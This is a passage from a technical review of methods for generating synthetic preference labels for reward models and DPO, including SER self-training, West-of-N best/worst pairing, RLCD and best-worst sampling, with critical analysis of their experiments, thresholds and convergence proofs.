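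Neither Yuan and colleagues nor *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* measured self-preference, which would have required pairs of responses that people consider equally good, with only one response in each pair written by the judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that its judge improved little on responses it had not written, but this result concerns accuracy on unfamiliar text and could occur with or without self-preference. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares the policy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, so self-preference by GPT-4 would lower the policy's win rate.

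The standard remedy is to have another model judge the responses, but the evidence for it in these experiments is mixed. In the first round of meta-rewarding, the researchers replaced the model's own scores with those of Starling-RM-34B, a much larger outside reward model. The policy's corrected win rate was 24.6%, against 27.9% when it judged itself, possibly because Starling had a length bias of its own. When Lee and colleagues replaced a judge of the policy's size with PaLM 2 L, the labels improved, and the reward model's accuracy on summaries rose from 66.4% to 74.2%. But PaLM 2 L belongs to the same family as the policy and is far more capable than the judge it replaced, so the gain more likely came from its greater ability than from its being a different model.

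## A reward model that labels its own training pairs

Using a language model as a judge requires a written prompt and usually a large model. A reward model can label pairs with less effort because it already scores every response. A developer who has trained one on seed data can run it over unlabelled pairs, mark the higher-scored response in each as preferred, and train it again on the labelled pairs. This is self-training, which researchers used for text classification and parsing well before they tried it on preferences.

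Huang, Fan and colleagues (*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, 2024) developed this idea into a method they call SER. They claim that a reward model trained on 15% of the human labels can label further pairs itself and become about as accurate as one trained on all the human labels.

SER uses response pairs from existing preference datasets and samples no new text. Huang and colleagues ignored most of the original labels and had the reward model label those pairs itself. The unlabelled pairs come from the same source as the test pairs, which favours self-training. A developer who wants to cover a new policy's responses has no existing pairs from that policy, and the experiments did not test that case.

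### The loop, step by step

Huang and colleagues split each dataset into 30% for supervised fine-tuning, 65% for reward modelling and 5% for PPO. They used the first part to fine-tune a base model to imitate the preferred responses. Starting from that model, they trained a reward model, which they call Loop 0, on 15% of the second part with its original labels. For HH-RLHF, this was about 11,500 pairs, because they used only the dataset's roughly 118,000 helpfulness pairs.

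The reward model then scores both responses in every unlabelled pair. The researchers put each score through the sigmoid $\sigma$ and treat the result, $p$, as the probability that the response is "good". Next they determine the model's "learning status":

- **Status 1:** enough pairs have one response above 0.55 and the other below 0.45.
- **Status 2:** too few pairs meet that condition, but enough have scores at least 0.3 apart.
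- **Stop:** too few pairs meet either condition.

On HH-RLHF, "enough" meant about 600. The status describes the whole reward model and determines which filter applies to the pairs. In Status 1, the filter keeps pairs in which one response scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. In Status 2, it keeps pairs whose scores differ by more than a set amount. The model is meant to learn first to tell good responses from bad ones, then to separate responses of similar quality.

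Suppose one pair scores 0.62 and 0.41. It meets the condition for Status 1, but its gap of 0.21 is too small for Status 2. Another pair scores 0.80 and 0.47. It fails the condition for Status 1 because 0.47 is not below 0.45, but its gap of 0.33 is large enough for Status 2. The second pair is supposed to be harder, yet the reward model's scores for it are further apart. A pair with nearly equal scores, such as 0.52 and 0.50, meets neither condition.

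The reward model then trains on the selected pairs with a margin loss,

$$\max\big(0,\; m - (p_w - p_l)\big),$$

where $p_w$ is the score of the response marked as preferred, $p_l$ the score of the other, and $m$ the desired margin. With an invented margin of 0.5, the first pair above has a loss of 0.29 and the second a loss of 0.17. Once the gap reaches the margin, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. Because the reward model wrote the labels itself, it already ranks every newly selected pair "correctly", and training on them only widens gaps that are already there. Any gain in accuracy has to come from the effect this has on other pairs.

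In the next loop, the retrained model scores the unlabelled pairs again, and the newly selected pairs join those from earlier loops. In the experiments, the first two loops used the Status 1 filter and the third used the Status 2 filter. The rule doesn't obviously explain this switch. Training widens gaps, so more pairs should pass 0.55 and 0.45 over time, which should keep the model in Status 1. Removing used pairs from the pool would explain the switch, but the published algorithm has no such step.

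### Accuracy before and after

The table shows the reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs. StackOverflow is a dataset of answers to programming questions, and its labels come from upvotes.

| Dataset | Base model | Loop 0 | After SER | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Llama 3 8B | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B | 61.4% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
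| UltraFeedback | Llama 2 13B | 66.5% | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| StackOverflow | Llama 3 8B | 69.0% | 70.8% | 69.0% |
| StackOverflow | Mistral 7B | 68.8% | 70.1% | 70.4% |
| StackOverflow | Llama 2 13B | 65.1% | 69.2% | 68.7% |

Across these three datasets and TL;DR, SER raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points over Loop 0, ending 0.3 points below the accuracy from training on all labels. Without StackOverflow, the gap is 0.6 points. Llama 2 13B averaged 1.1 points below training on all labels, while the two smaller models matched it. Huang and colleagues attribute this to larger models making better use of extra labels, but they tested only one larger model here, and it is from an older generation than Llama 3.

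Most of the improvement came early, with the first loop adding 4.5 points on average. The second loop, which repeated the filter for easy pairs, added the least, and Llama 2 13B's accuracy on UltraFeedback fell. The researchers concluded that adding more easy pairs would help little, and they credit the third loop's gains to harder pairs. That may be right, but the third loop also added more data and training, so its gain doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

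The reward models trained on UltraFeedback also improved on RewardBench. The unweighted mean of its four category scores rose from 59.2% to 74.6% for Llama 3 8B, from 57.5% to 67.3% for Mistral 7B and from 63.2% to 70.7% for Llama 2 13B. Training on all labels gave means of 73.3%, 67.7% and 70.5%, respectively. The averages printed in the paper differ from these means by up to 7 points and sometimes change whether SER or full labelling scores higher, so the category scores are safer to rely on.

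### Policies trained with the SER reward models

Huang and colleagues also used PPO to train policies on HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4o compare the policies' answers with those of the fine-tuned model from which PPO started and those of a policy trained with an all-labels reward model. The prompts came from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a harder set.

| Base model and benchmark | Against the fine-tuned model (win / tie / loss) | Against the all-labels policy (win / tie / loss) |
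|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MT-Bench | 36% / 35% / 29% | 30% / 34% / 36% |
| Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | 23% / 62% / 15% | 19% / 67% / 14% |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 14% / 76% / 10% | 12% / 73% / 15% |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 8% / 87% / 5% | 7% / 88% / 5% |

With ties left out, only Mistral's leads over the fine-tuned model are larger than chance would usually produce. No SER policy differs clearly from its all-labels counterpart. Neither comparison directly tests the value of the pseudo-labels, because neither includes a policy trained with the Loop 0 reward model. Malik and colleagues found that reward models of very different accuracy can produce similar policies, so such a policy would quite possibly have done as well.

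### The low starting point

The first HH-RLHF reward model (Loop 0) was trained on about 11,500 labelled pairs and reached 56.9% accuracy, barely better than guessing. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) reports much higher accuracy for ordinary reward models on this dataset: 68.4% for Pythia-2.8B, a much smaller model, and 71.7% for Llama-7B-chat. These models probably had many more labelled pairs, and the test pairs may differ, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that Loop 0 had a lot of room for improvement of any kind.

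Some of Loop 0's room for improvement may have come from too little training rather than too few labels. Over all its loops, SER used more than three times as many training examples as Loop 0, though only about half as many as the full dataset provides. The researchers also trained the reward models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them. They used a learning rate of 0.00002, the same as for supervised fine-tuning, but LoRA usually works best with a much higher one. A simple control would be to train Loop 0 on its own labelled pairs for as many steps as SER takes. Without that control, the 11.7-point gain is an upper estimate of what the pseudo-labels contributed.

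Huang and colleagues also replaced the human labels in the HH-RLHF seed data with labels from GPT-4o, and SER still reached 67.6%, only 0.9 points less than with human labels. The final accuracy evidently did not depend much on where the first labels came from. In a further run, SER with 60% of the human labels reached 71.8%, above the 70.5% for all human labels. This result is more interesting because the starting point must have been stronger, but they do not give the accuracy of a reward model trained on that 60% alone.

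He, Wang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the same dependence in a similar method in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*. They gave Llama 3 8B only a sixteenth of the available labels because starting with more, such as a quarter, tended to leave little for unlabelled data to improve. So the gain depends partly on how small the researchers make the seed set.

The 15% figure also understates how much human judgement went into SER. The reward model was built from a model fine-tuned on the preferred responses in 30% of the pairs, and someone had to choose those responses. The seed data for the reward model add 15% of 65%, or just under 10%. SER therefore uses preference labels from about 40% of the dataset, while the all-labels version uses 95%. Imitating a preferred response teaches a model something about preferences, though less than comparing it with a rejected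 one. A developer who can fine-tune on good responses from elsewhere would not need the preference labels used for fine-tuning.

### When all the labels add nothing

SER looks best on StackOverflow, but the comparison with full labelling is least informative there. With Llama 3 8B, training on 15% of the labels (Loop 0) already gave 69.0% accuracy, the same as training on all of them. SER reached 70.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that self-training produces a more diverse distribution of data, but that can't be the whole explanation, since SER selects from pairs that the full dataset already contains.

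Cleaner labels are a more likely explanation. Upvotes depend on when someone posted an answer and how many people saw it, as well as on its quality. A reward model that learned the general pattern from the first 15% may label individual pairs correctly more often than the votes do, and its filter drops pairs it labels with low confidence. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that preference datasets contain incorrect and ambiguous labels. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) found that dropping some pairs can help even without relabelling. On HH-RLHF, a reward model trained only on pairs that the researchers classed as robust led to a better policy than one trained on the full set.

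Training on the pairs that SER selects, but with their original labels, would separate the two effects. If accuracy stayed the same, the gain would be due to the filter. The 1.8-point gain might also be ordinary variation between training runs. The lack of improvement from full labelling may be specific to this set-up, because the other two base models gained 1.6 and 3.6 points from the extra StackOverflow labels. In *Llama 2* (2023), more human pairs generally improved the reward models, and the gains showed no sign yet of levelling off.

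*Skywork-Reward-V2* filters existing preference pairs while still using their original labels. In the second stage, the researchers ran their best reward model over tens of millions of pairs. They kept the recorded label where the model gave it a probability above 0.5 and used language models to decide the rest. They also trained a gold reward model on the human-verified pairs. From the unverified pool, they kept pairs whose original label agreed with the gold model and with either the language models or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this check without further labelling. The 0.5 threshold is useful here because the recorded labels come from another source, so the model's agreement is some evidence that they are correct. In SER, the model assigns the labels itself, so every label would pass the same threshold.

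### How confident is 0.55?

The Status 1 thresholds of 0.55 and 0.45 correspond to roughly a 60% predicted chance that people prefer the first response. Undoing the sigmoid gives raw scores of 0.20 and −0.20, and the Bradley-Terry model converts that gap of 0.40 into the 60%. SER uses a margin loss, so its scores may not follow that model exactly, but a pair that barely passes is hardly a confident judgement. Huang and colleagues also tried 0.65 with 0.35 and 0.75 with 0.25, which correspond to 78% and 90%. They chose the most lenient values they tried, including the 0.3 gap for Status 2, so the best setting may lie outside the range they searched, and perhaps the filter hardly matters.

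He et al. used a stricter rule. Their model reads both responses together and gives the probability that each is the better one, and they kept only pairs where the higher probability was at least 0.8. Of the two worked examples above, the pair at 0.80 and 0.47 would be kept because it converts to a probability of 0.82. The pair at 0.62 and 0.41 converts to 0.70 and would be dropped.

A lenient threshold can still be reasonable if the model is underconfident. He and colleagues found underconfidence in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, after its first training on human labels. Most of its probabilities lay near 0.5, and in the middle of the range it was right more often than they implied. If SER's first reward model were also underconfident in this way, labels with a nominal 60% probability would be correct more than 60% of the time. One can check this by holding back some of the seed pairs from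 training and measuring the model's accuracy on those that pass the filter.

Another weakness of the Status 1 cut-offs is that they apply to individual scores, while pairwise training fixes only the gap between two scores. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerSPL* that the rejected response to one prompt can therefore score far above the preferred response to another. SER's margin loss also doesn't fix the level of the scores. If both scores in the pair at 0.80 and 0.47 fell by 0.1, the loss would not change, but the pair, now at 0.70 and 0.37, would count as "easy". The loss does not tie 0.5 to the boundary between good and bad responses. The Status 2 filter avoids this problem because it uses only the difference between the scores.

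### What the convergence theorem assumes

Huang and colleagues give a theorem that the reward model's accuracy never falls from one loop to the next and converges. The theorem assumes that the first reward model is right more than half the time and that, in every loop, the reward model's confident labels are right with a probability of at least $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is greater than 0.5.

These assumptions are not enough to prove that retraining on mostly correct labels cannot lower accuracy. That claim is the proof's central step, but it has only informal support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model ranks 570 of 1,000 unlabelled pairs correctly. It is confident about 300 of them and right on 180 of these, so $\alpha$ is 0.6. If its confident choices all favour the longer response, it may learn from them that longer is better. If that rule is right on only half of the other 700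 pairs, the model now ranks 180 + 350 = 530 pairs correctly. Accuracy has fallen from 57% to 53%, even though both assumptions hold.

If the confident labels are mostly wrong, retraining pushes the scores further in the wrong direction. The gaps between them grow, so the filter admits more wrong labels in the next loop. The stop rule gives no protection, because it counts confident pairs and does not check whether they are correct. Huang and colleagues say themselves that their filtering strategies are empirical and that SER still needs a rigorous theoretical analysis. (A later section covers why confident errors persist.)

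Experiments on mathematics problems have shown such a spiral in policies, though not in reward models. In these experiments, the policy answers each problem many times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a set of competition problems where almost all the labels were wrong. During training, its answers became nearly unanimous and its accuracy fell to zero. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the labels grew less accurate before performance collapsed, and that masking the wrong labels, which required knowing the true answers, kept training stable.

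One precaution is to stop updating the labels. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), training was more stable with labels from a fixed earlier version of the policy than with labels that changed as the policy did, and performance was similar. SER relabels only a few times, which may be why it did not have this problem. Its first loop, which uses labels from the fixed Loop 0 model, produced the largest gain.

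### Other semi-supervised reward models

The closest comparison is semi-supervised reward modeling (SSRM), by He and colleagues. They combined eight public datasets, about 700,000 pairs, and treated most of the labels as missing. In each round, their model labelled the remaining unlabelled pairs, and they trained it on the pairs it labelled confidently together with all the human-labelled pairs. They also tested PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model already trained to compare responses, on another dataset without using that dataset's labels. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

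| Model | Share of labels used | Before SSRM | After three rounds | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 1/4 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1/16 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| PairRM | none | 58.0% | 70.1% | – |

In SSRM, self-training closed about three quarters of the gap to full labelling for Gemma-2B and almost nine tenths for Llama 3 8B. SER closed 86% of the gap with Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF. The similar figures make it less likely that SER's result was a fluke, but they don't show that the methods are equally good, because the two studies used different data and tests. Neither study had a control with the same amount of training on the original labels.

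The averages also obscure the smaller models' poor results on RewardBench's "Chat Hard" category. Gemma-2B scored 36.0% before self-training and 35.7% after it, both well below chance. PairRM fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, even though its overall average rose by 12 points. He and colleagues explain that the ordinary chat category tends to favour longer responses and the hard one shorter responses, and that a small model struggles to satisfy both. The larger Llama 3 8B improved from 40.8% to 59.2%. In the smaller models, confident self-labelling therefore left a probable length bias in place or strengthened it.

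He and colleagues also ran the policy comparison that is missing for SER. They labelled the same pairs with the reward model from before self-training and the one from after it, then trained a Gemma-2B policy on each set of labels with DPO. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave the policy trained on the earlier model's labels 1.76 out of 10 and the policy trained on the later model's labels 2.29, compared with 1.41 for the untrained policy. The later model's labels produced the higher score, but all three scores are very low.

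No independent replication of SER's experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, although Tao and colleagues included SER in a comparison of augmentation methods, discussed in a later section. Most of the newer work changes the design. *GRAM-R$^2$* (2025) applies self-training to a reward model that writes out its reasons, and identifies the spread of errors from noisy pseudo-labels as a main challenge. *ConsistRM* (2026) combines the labels each example received in earlier rounds with the model's current preference, so that a single erratic judgement has less influence. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) sets its labelling threshold using the human-labelled pairs and gradually shifts the weight of training to unpaired responses, but it trains a policy rather than a reward model.

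Xu and colleagues report the most recent results for reward models, in a setting where each user has separate preferences and only a few labelled pairs. Their method, PerSPL, fixes the level of the scores by penalising labelled pairs whose average score is far from zero. It then uses each user's labelled pairs to estimate how likely the user is to prefer a response with a given score, labels single responses on that basis, and leaves out the doubtful ones. They reinitialise the reward model with random weights before each new round.

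On real users' choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, PerSPL reached 83.0% accuracy for users seen in training and 81.0% for new users. LoRe, a method with the same scoring layer but no unlabelled data, reached 81.3% and 78.4%. On TL;DR, with 100 labelled examples per seen user, PerSPL's lead over LoRe for those users was much larger, at 70.7% against 65.3%. But MRM, another method without unlabelled data, reached 70.0%, so learning better from the existing labels was enough for most of that improvement.

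## Pairing the best and worst of many sampled responses

SER labels existing pairs, so its developer can only choose which ones to keep. A developer who samples new responses can also choose which two to compare. If a reward model ranks 64 responses to one prompt, it may easily put the 30th and 31st in the wrong order, but it is much less likely to confuse the first with the last. Pace and colleagues therefore designed West-of-N (short for best-of-N plus worst-of-N) to pair the top response with the bottom one and discard the rest.

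### The algorithm

West-of-N starts from human-labelled pairs, a policy and a set of prompts without labels.

1. Train a base preference model on the human pairs.
2. Sample N responses to each unlabelled prompt from the policy.
3. Use the base model to find the best and worst of the N, and record them as preferred and rejected.
4. Optionally, filter the resulting pairs.
5. Train a new reward model on equal numbers of human and new pairs.

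The base model can be a different kind of model from the final reward model. The final model has to score single responses for PPO, but the base model only has to compare responses to label them. Pace and colleagues therefore used a base model that reads two responses together and outputs "A" or "B". Such pairwise models can be more accurate than models that score one response at a time, because their outputs do not have to fit on a single scale.

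Judging every pair of the 64 responses would take 2,016 comparisons, so the researchers ran a knockout tournament. It starts with 32 random matches. Winners then play winners, and losers play losers, until one response has won every match and another has lost every match. The best response has to win six matches in a row, so with an imperfect base model the tournament returns a very good response, but not always the best.

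### What the theorem guarantees

Let $P^*(a \succ b)$ be the true probability that people prefer response $a$ to response $b$, and $P_\theta(a \succ b)$ the base model's estimate. Pace and colleagues assume that the two differ by at most $\epsilon$ for every prompt and every pair of responses. They conclude that

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} P^*(y_{\text{best}} \succ y_{\text{worst}}) \;\ge\; 1 - 2\epsilon.$$

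The proof is short. With enough samples, the base model is at least as confident about the selected pair as about any other pair $(a, b)$ that the policy can write. In the limit, therefore,

$$P^*(y_{\text{best}} \succ y_{\text{worst}}) \ge P_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \succ y_{\text{worst}}) - \epsilon \ge P_\theta(a \succ b) - \epsilon \ge P^*(a \succ b) - 2\epsilon.$$

The first and last steps use the assumption about $\epsilon$, and the middle step uses the selection. If the policy can generate at least one pair on which everyone would agree, then $P^*(a \succ b) = 1$ for that pair and the result follows.

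The proof assumes this last condition, which fails for some prompts. A decent policy asked for the capital of France may write 64 answers that people like about equally. If people would agree only 80% of the time on the clearest pair the policy can write, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the guarantee drops from 0.8 to 0.6.

The assumption about $\epsilon$ is a bigger problem, because $\epsilon$ is the largest error on any pair, not the average. The guarantee beats a coin flip only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.25. If the base model gives 0.9 to a single pair where the true probability is 0.2, $\epsilon$ is at least 0.7 and the guarantee is worthless. On TL;DR, the base model disagreed with the human label on 27.5% of test pairs. Some of those labels are themselves doubtful, so this figure does not determine $\epsilon$, but an error below 0.25 on every possible pair seems very unlikely. Selection also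 makes large errors more likely to matter, because it is meant to find the pair with the highest estimated probability, and the model's worst overestimates are among the candidates. Pace and colleagues acknowledge that selection with a large N could exploit the base model's mistakes in this way.

### Selection magnifies quality and error alike

A simple example shows what can happen when errors have no upper limit. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any difference between two scores is then a difference in quality and half is a difference in error. If the scores are $d$ apart, the higher-scored response is truly better with probability $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the score gaps that each N produces gives these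 results:

| Responses sampled | Preferred response's average lead in quality | Its average lead in error | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 92% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 99% |
| 64 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 99.9% |

The leads are measured in standard deviations. Normal errors can be arbitrarily large, so the theorem's assumption fails here, but nearly every label is still correct at N = 64. A small $\epsilon$ is sufficient for accurate labels but not necessary.

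Pairs with accurate labels can still be harmful. At N = 64, the preferred and rejected responses differ as much in scoring error as in quality. If the error is a bias towards long responses, the preferred response is both much better and much longer than the rejected one. Almost all the labels are correct, but a reward model trained on the pairs could learn to reward quality, length or a mixture, because each would fit the labels well. The human-labelled pairs in the other half of the training data can help to separate quality from length, provided the labellers did not also favour long responses.

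The outcome also depends on how often extreme scoring errors occur. Suppose one response in 100 contains a quirk, such as a confident closing line, that gives it a very high score regardless of its quality. Such a response would appear in about 2% of pairs with N = 2, but for 47% of prompts with N = 64, and it would always be chosen as the best. Most of these labels would still be right, because the losing response is the worst of 64, but nearly half of the reward model's new training pairs would have the quirk on the winning side.

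### Experiments with T5 and Gemma

Pace and colleagues trained base models on half of each dataset's human pairs and took prompts for new pairs from the other half. They used T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, for TL;DR and HH-RLHF, and Gemma 2B for UltraFeedback. On TL;DR, they compared West-of-N with two simpler ways of pairing the policy's responses. The last column of the table shows how often a separate rater, trained on held-out human pairs, rated the reward model's pick from 64 responses above an ordinary response.

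| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on human pairs | Accuracy on high-confidence human pairs | Win rate of best-of-64 picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human pairs | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| Plus two random responses, labelled by the base model | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| Plus best of N against a random response | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| Plus best of N against worst of N | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

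With two random responses (N = 2), the base model has to label every pair, even when the responses are close in quality, and the new pairs made the reward model slightly worse on all three measures. As N increased, the pairs began to improve the reward model, and the gain kept growing up to N = 64. GPT-4 also agreed with more of the labels as N grew, and eventually agreed with them more often than with high-confidence human labels. This fits the normal-error example, although some of the agreement may come from preferences that GPT-4 shares with the base model.

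Label errors do not fully explain the results in the table. In the normal-error example, pairing the best of 64 responses with a random one gives about 90% correct labels, far more than pairing two random responses. Yet in the experiment, best-versus-random pairs gave the lowest accuracy on human pairs. The kind of response that is rejected evidently also matters.

Across the datasets, West-of-N raised accuracy by up to about 2.3 points. Pace and colleagues cite Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 finding that doubling the amount of human data adds about 1 point. In their own experiments, West-of-N helped at least about as much as using all the human pairs. They also trained TL;DR policies by PPO with each reward model, and GPT-4 rated the West-of-N policy above the one whose reward model was trained on all the human pairs.

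Extra training is a less likely explanation here than in the SER experiments, because the researchers describe a single training schedule for reward models (20,000 steps of eight pairs each) and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

On TL;DR, the new reward model only matched the pairwise base model's accuracy of 72.5%. Here West-of-N transferred what the pairwise model had already learned from the same human labels to a model that scores single responses. This transfer is useful because PPO needs such scores, but it requires no new information about preferences. On the other datasets, the new reward models matched or surpassed their base models.

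The gains were smaller when the base model was less accurate, as on HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs (66.9%). This is a problem for people who use augmentation because they have few labels. Even half of TL;DR is about 32,000 human pairs, and a base model trained on a few hundred might be much worse at picking the best and worst responses. West-of-N also improved the reward model with Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, but GPT-4 had supplied the original labels.

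### Filters and on-policy text

Pace and colleagues tested two optional filters on TL;DR. One keeps only the pairs the base model is most confident about, which improved both accuracy on human pairs and the quality of best-of-64 picks. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, had found that keeping only confident labels on human-labelled summaries hurt the reward model. Pace and colleagues suggest that filtering made the human dataset too small, whereas a developer can always sample more responses. They add that a person's label on a close pair still contains information about human preferences, while the base model's label is mostly a guess.

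The other filter is meant to select text that the policy is likely to write. It keeps the pairs whose two responses have the highest combined log-probability under the policy. It raised accuracy less than the confidence filter but led to better best-of-64 picks. Because it adds up log-probabilities without dividing by length, it probably also removes many long responses, and a preference for short summaries could explain some of its effect.

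The West-of-N paper also attributes the method's gains to the use of on-policy text. The policy assigns very low probability to the responses in the human pairs, while its own samples are orders of magnitude more likely. Choosing the best and worst of N samples gives less typical responses as N grows, but even at N = 64 they remained far more likely than those in the human dataset.

On-policy text was not enough by itself, since the N = 2 pairs were also on-policy and did not help. It is harder to tell how much on-policy text adds to best-worst selection, because none of the comparisons used the best and worst of 64 responses from a different model.

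The researchers repeated the procedure over several rounds. After training a policy with the new reward model, they sampled fresh responses from that policy, used the latest reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the reward model again on half human and half new pairs. Over the rounds, the gain in accuracy on human pairs shrank, while the best-of-64 picks kept improving. Pace and colleagues again attribute the difference to the human test pairs being off-policy. If they are right, a developer who watched only accuracy on old human pairs would stop too early. The raters were not trained on the pseudo-labels, so the improvement in the picks did not come simply from the reward model scoring its own choices. However, one rater was trained on the same human dataset and could share biases with the reward model that come from those labels.

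### West-of-N against labels from a judge

Pace and colleagues also compared West-of-N with RLAIF, using PaLM 2 Bison as the judge. They again combined the new pairs with human ones. West-of-N gave larger gains overall, although RLAIF did well on TL;DR and helpful dialogue when GPT-4 rated the results. They attribute RLAIF's smaller gains to the inaccuracy of the judge, which could not always recognise harmful content as well as people could.

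The comparison between RLAIF and West-of-N changed both the labeller and the responses being labelled. For RLAIF, the judge labelled off-policy response pairs from the human datasets. For West-of-N, the base model chose the best and worst of 64 fresh responses from the policy. Having the judge choose from the same 64 would have been a fairer test of the two labellers.

The methods can also be combined. In another experiment, the researchers trained the base model on RLAIF labels alone and then applied West-of-N. The resulting reward model performed similarly to one that started from human labels. Training it used no human preference labels except any that the judge had learned from.

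### Deciding the winner before sampling

Another family of methods avoids ranking by making one response worse on purpose. *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation; Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives a model two opposite versions of each prompt, one encouraging it to follow a principle, such as being harmless, and the other encouraging it to violate that principle. The method automatically labels the response to the first version as preferred. For the earlier question about sugar, a developer might ask once for an accurate answer and once for an inaccurate one, then store both answers under the original question.

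Yang and colleagues trained a preference model on such pairs and used it for reinforcement learning. The resulting policies did better than RLAIF policies on harmlessness, helpfulness and writing story outlines, whether a 7-billion or a 30-billion-parameter model had written the pairs. Using opposite prompts makes the responses differ more and the labels less noisy, because two responses sampled from the same prompt are often hard to tell apart. As with the deliberately mismatched answers of Wang and colleagues, the label comes from a rule that a person wrote.

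The rule can fail for a particular pair, because a model may misunderstand the negative prompt or write a good answer anyway. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) makes this objection to RLCD and describes a method in which the model also scores the two responses, again using opposite prompts, before DPO training.

The responses may also be unlike anything the policy would normally write. When Pace and colleagues recreated RLCD for TL;DR, they asked for summaries with opposite adjectives, such as "coherent" and "incoherent" or "accurate" and "inaccurate". Their T5 policy could not follow such requests, so they used PaLM 2 Bison to write the summaries. West-of-N gave larger gains than RLCD, and they attribute the difference to RLCD's off-policy text. A reward model can easily reject a deliberately incoherent summary, but learning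 to do so helps little when the policy's summaries are all coherent and some leave out the main point.

In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) controlled the quality gap within each pair by prompting a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for responses with specified scores. They requested the preferred response at 10 out of 10 and the rejected one at 3 in the first round, 5 in the second and 7 in the third, so that the pairs became harder as the policy improved. Using an outside reward model, they confirmed that requests for higher scores produced better responses on average. They also had to delete phrases such as "here is a 10-score answer", which would have revealed the label.

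Xu and colleagues trained only policies, using a variant of DPO called SimPO, and started from a model that had already learned from preference pairs. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.5% to 25.9% over three rounds, but only to 23.7% when they kept the lower requested score at 3 throughout. Self-rewarding with the same base model ended at 19.7%, probably because the small model was a poor judge and gave about 80% of responses a score of 4 out of 5. They also offer a proof that requesting higher scores leads to better responses. The proof assumes most of what it needs to show, namely that the scores the model associates with a response centre on that response's true quality.

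A developer can instead improve an ordinary response and use the improved version as the winner. In *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024) used 18,000 prompts with reference answers to train a model to rewrite the policy's responses so that they came closer to those answers. In each round, the rewriter improved the current policy's responses to about 50,000 new prompts. The improved version became the preferred response and the original the rejected one. The researchers then used a reward model to remove pairs whose scores were too close, because later policies often wrote responses that needed no improvement.

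After four rounds, the Llama 3 8B policy had a length-controlled win rate of 32.1% on AlpacaEval 2, while a policy trained on the best and worst of five samples reached 14.2%. This gap overstates the weakness of best-worst pairs, because the reference answers came from GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model. Fine-tuning the same Llama directly on those answers, without preference pairs, gave 20.1%. Adding preference pairs that set the reference answers against the fine-tuned model's own responses raised this to 24.6%. The remaining 7.5 points of the four-round policy's win rate are a fairer estimate of what the rewriting and the extra prompts contributed. Dong and colleagues did not measure whether their pairs would improve a reward model.

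### When the worst response is too bad

Developers also use best-worst pairs for DPO, typically with about five samples per prompt. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether more samples would help. They sampled up to 400 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with an outside reward model, ArmoRM, and trained policies on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Results for the other three models also fluctuated or eventually declined.

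To find out which end of the ranking was responsible, they calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores for each prompt. They then picked responses near set points on this scale and trained a separate policy on each combination. The table shows length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples.

| Rejected response | Preferred: highest score | Preferred: near $\mu + 2\sigma$ |
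|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Near $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Near $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Near $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Near $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Near $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4% | – |

Xiao and colleagues emphasise $\mu - 2\sigma$ as the best score for the rejected response, but in the first column, anything from $\mu - 2\sigma$ up to the mean works about equally well. Pairs clearly do worse when their scores are too close together or when they include the lowest score. If the scores were normally distributed, the lowest of 400 would be about $3\sigma$ below the mean, only one standard deviation below the best choice, yet the win rate drops by 7 points. This suggests that the worst response is often a different kind of failure, such as text that breaks off or repeats itself. Reading a few dozen of these responses would be an easy way to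 check.

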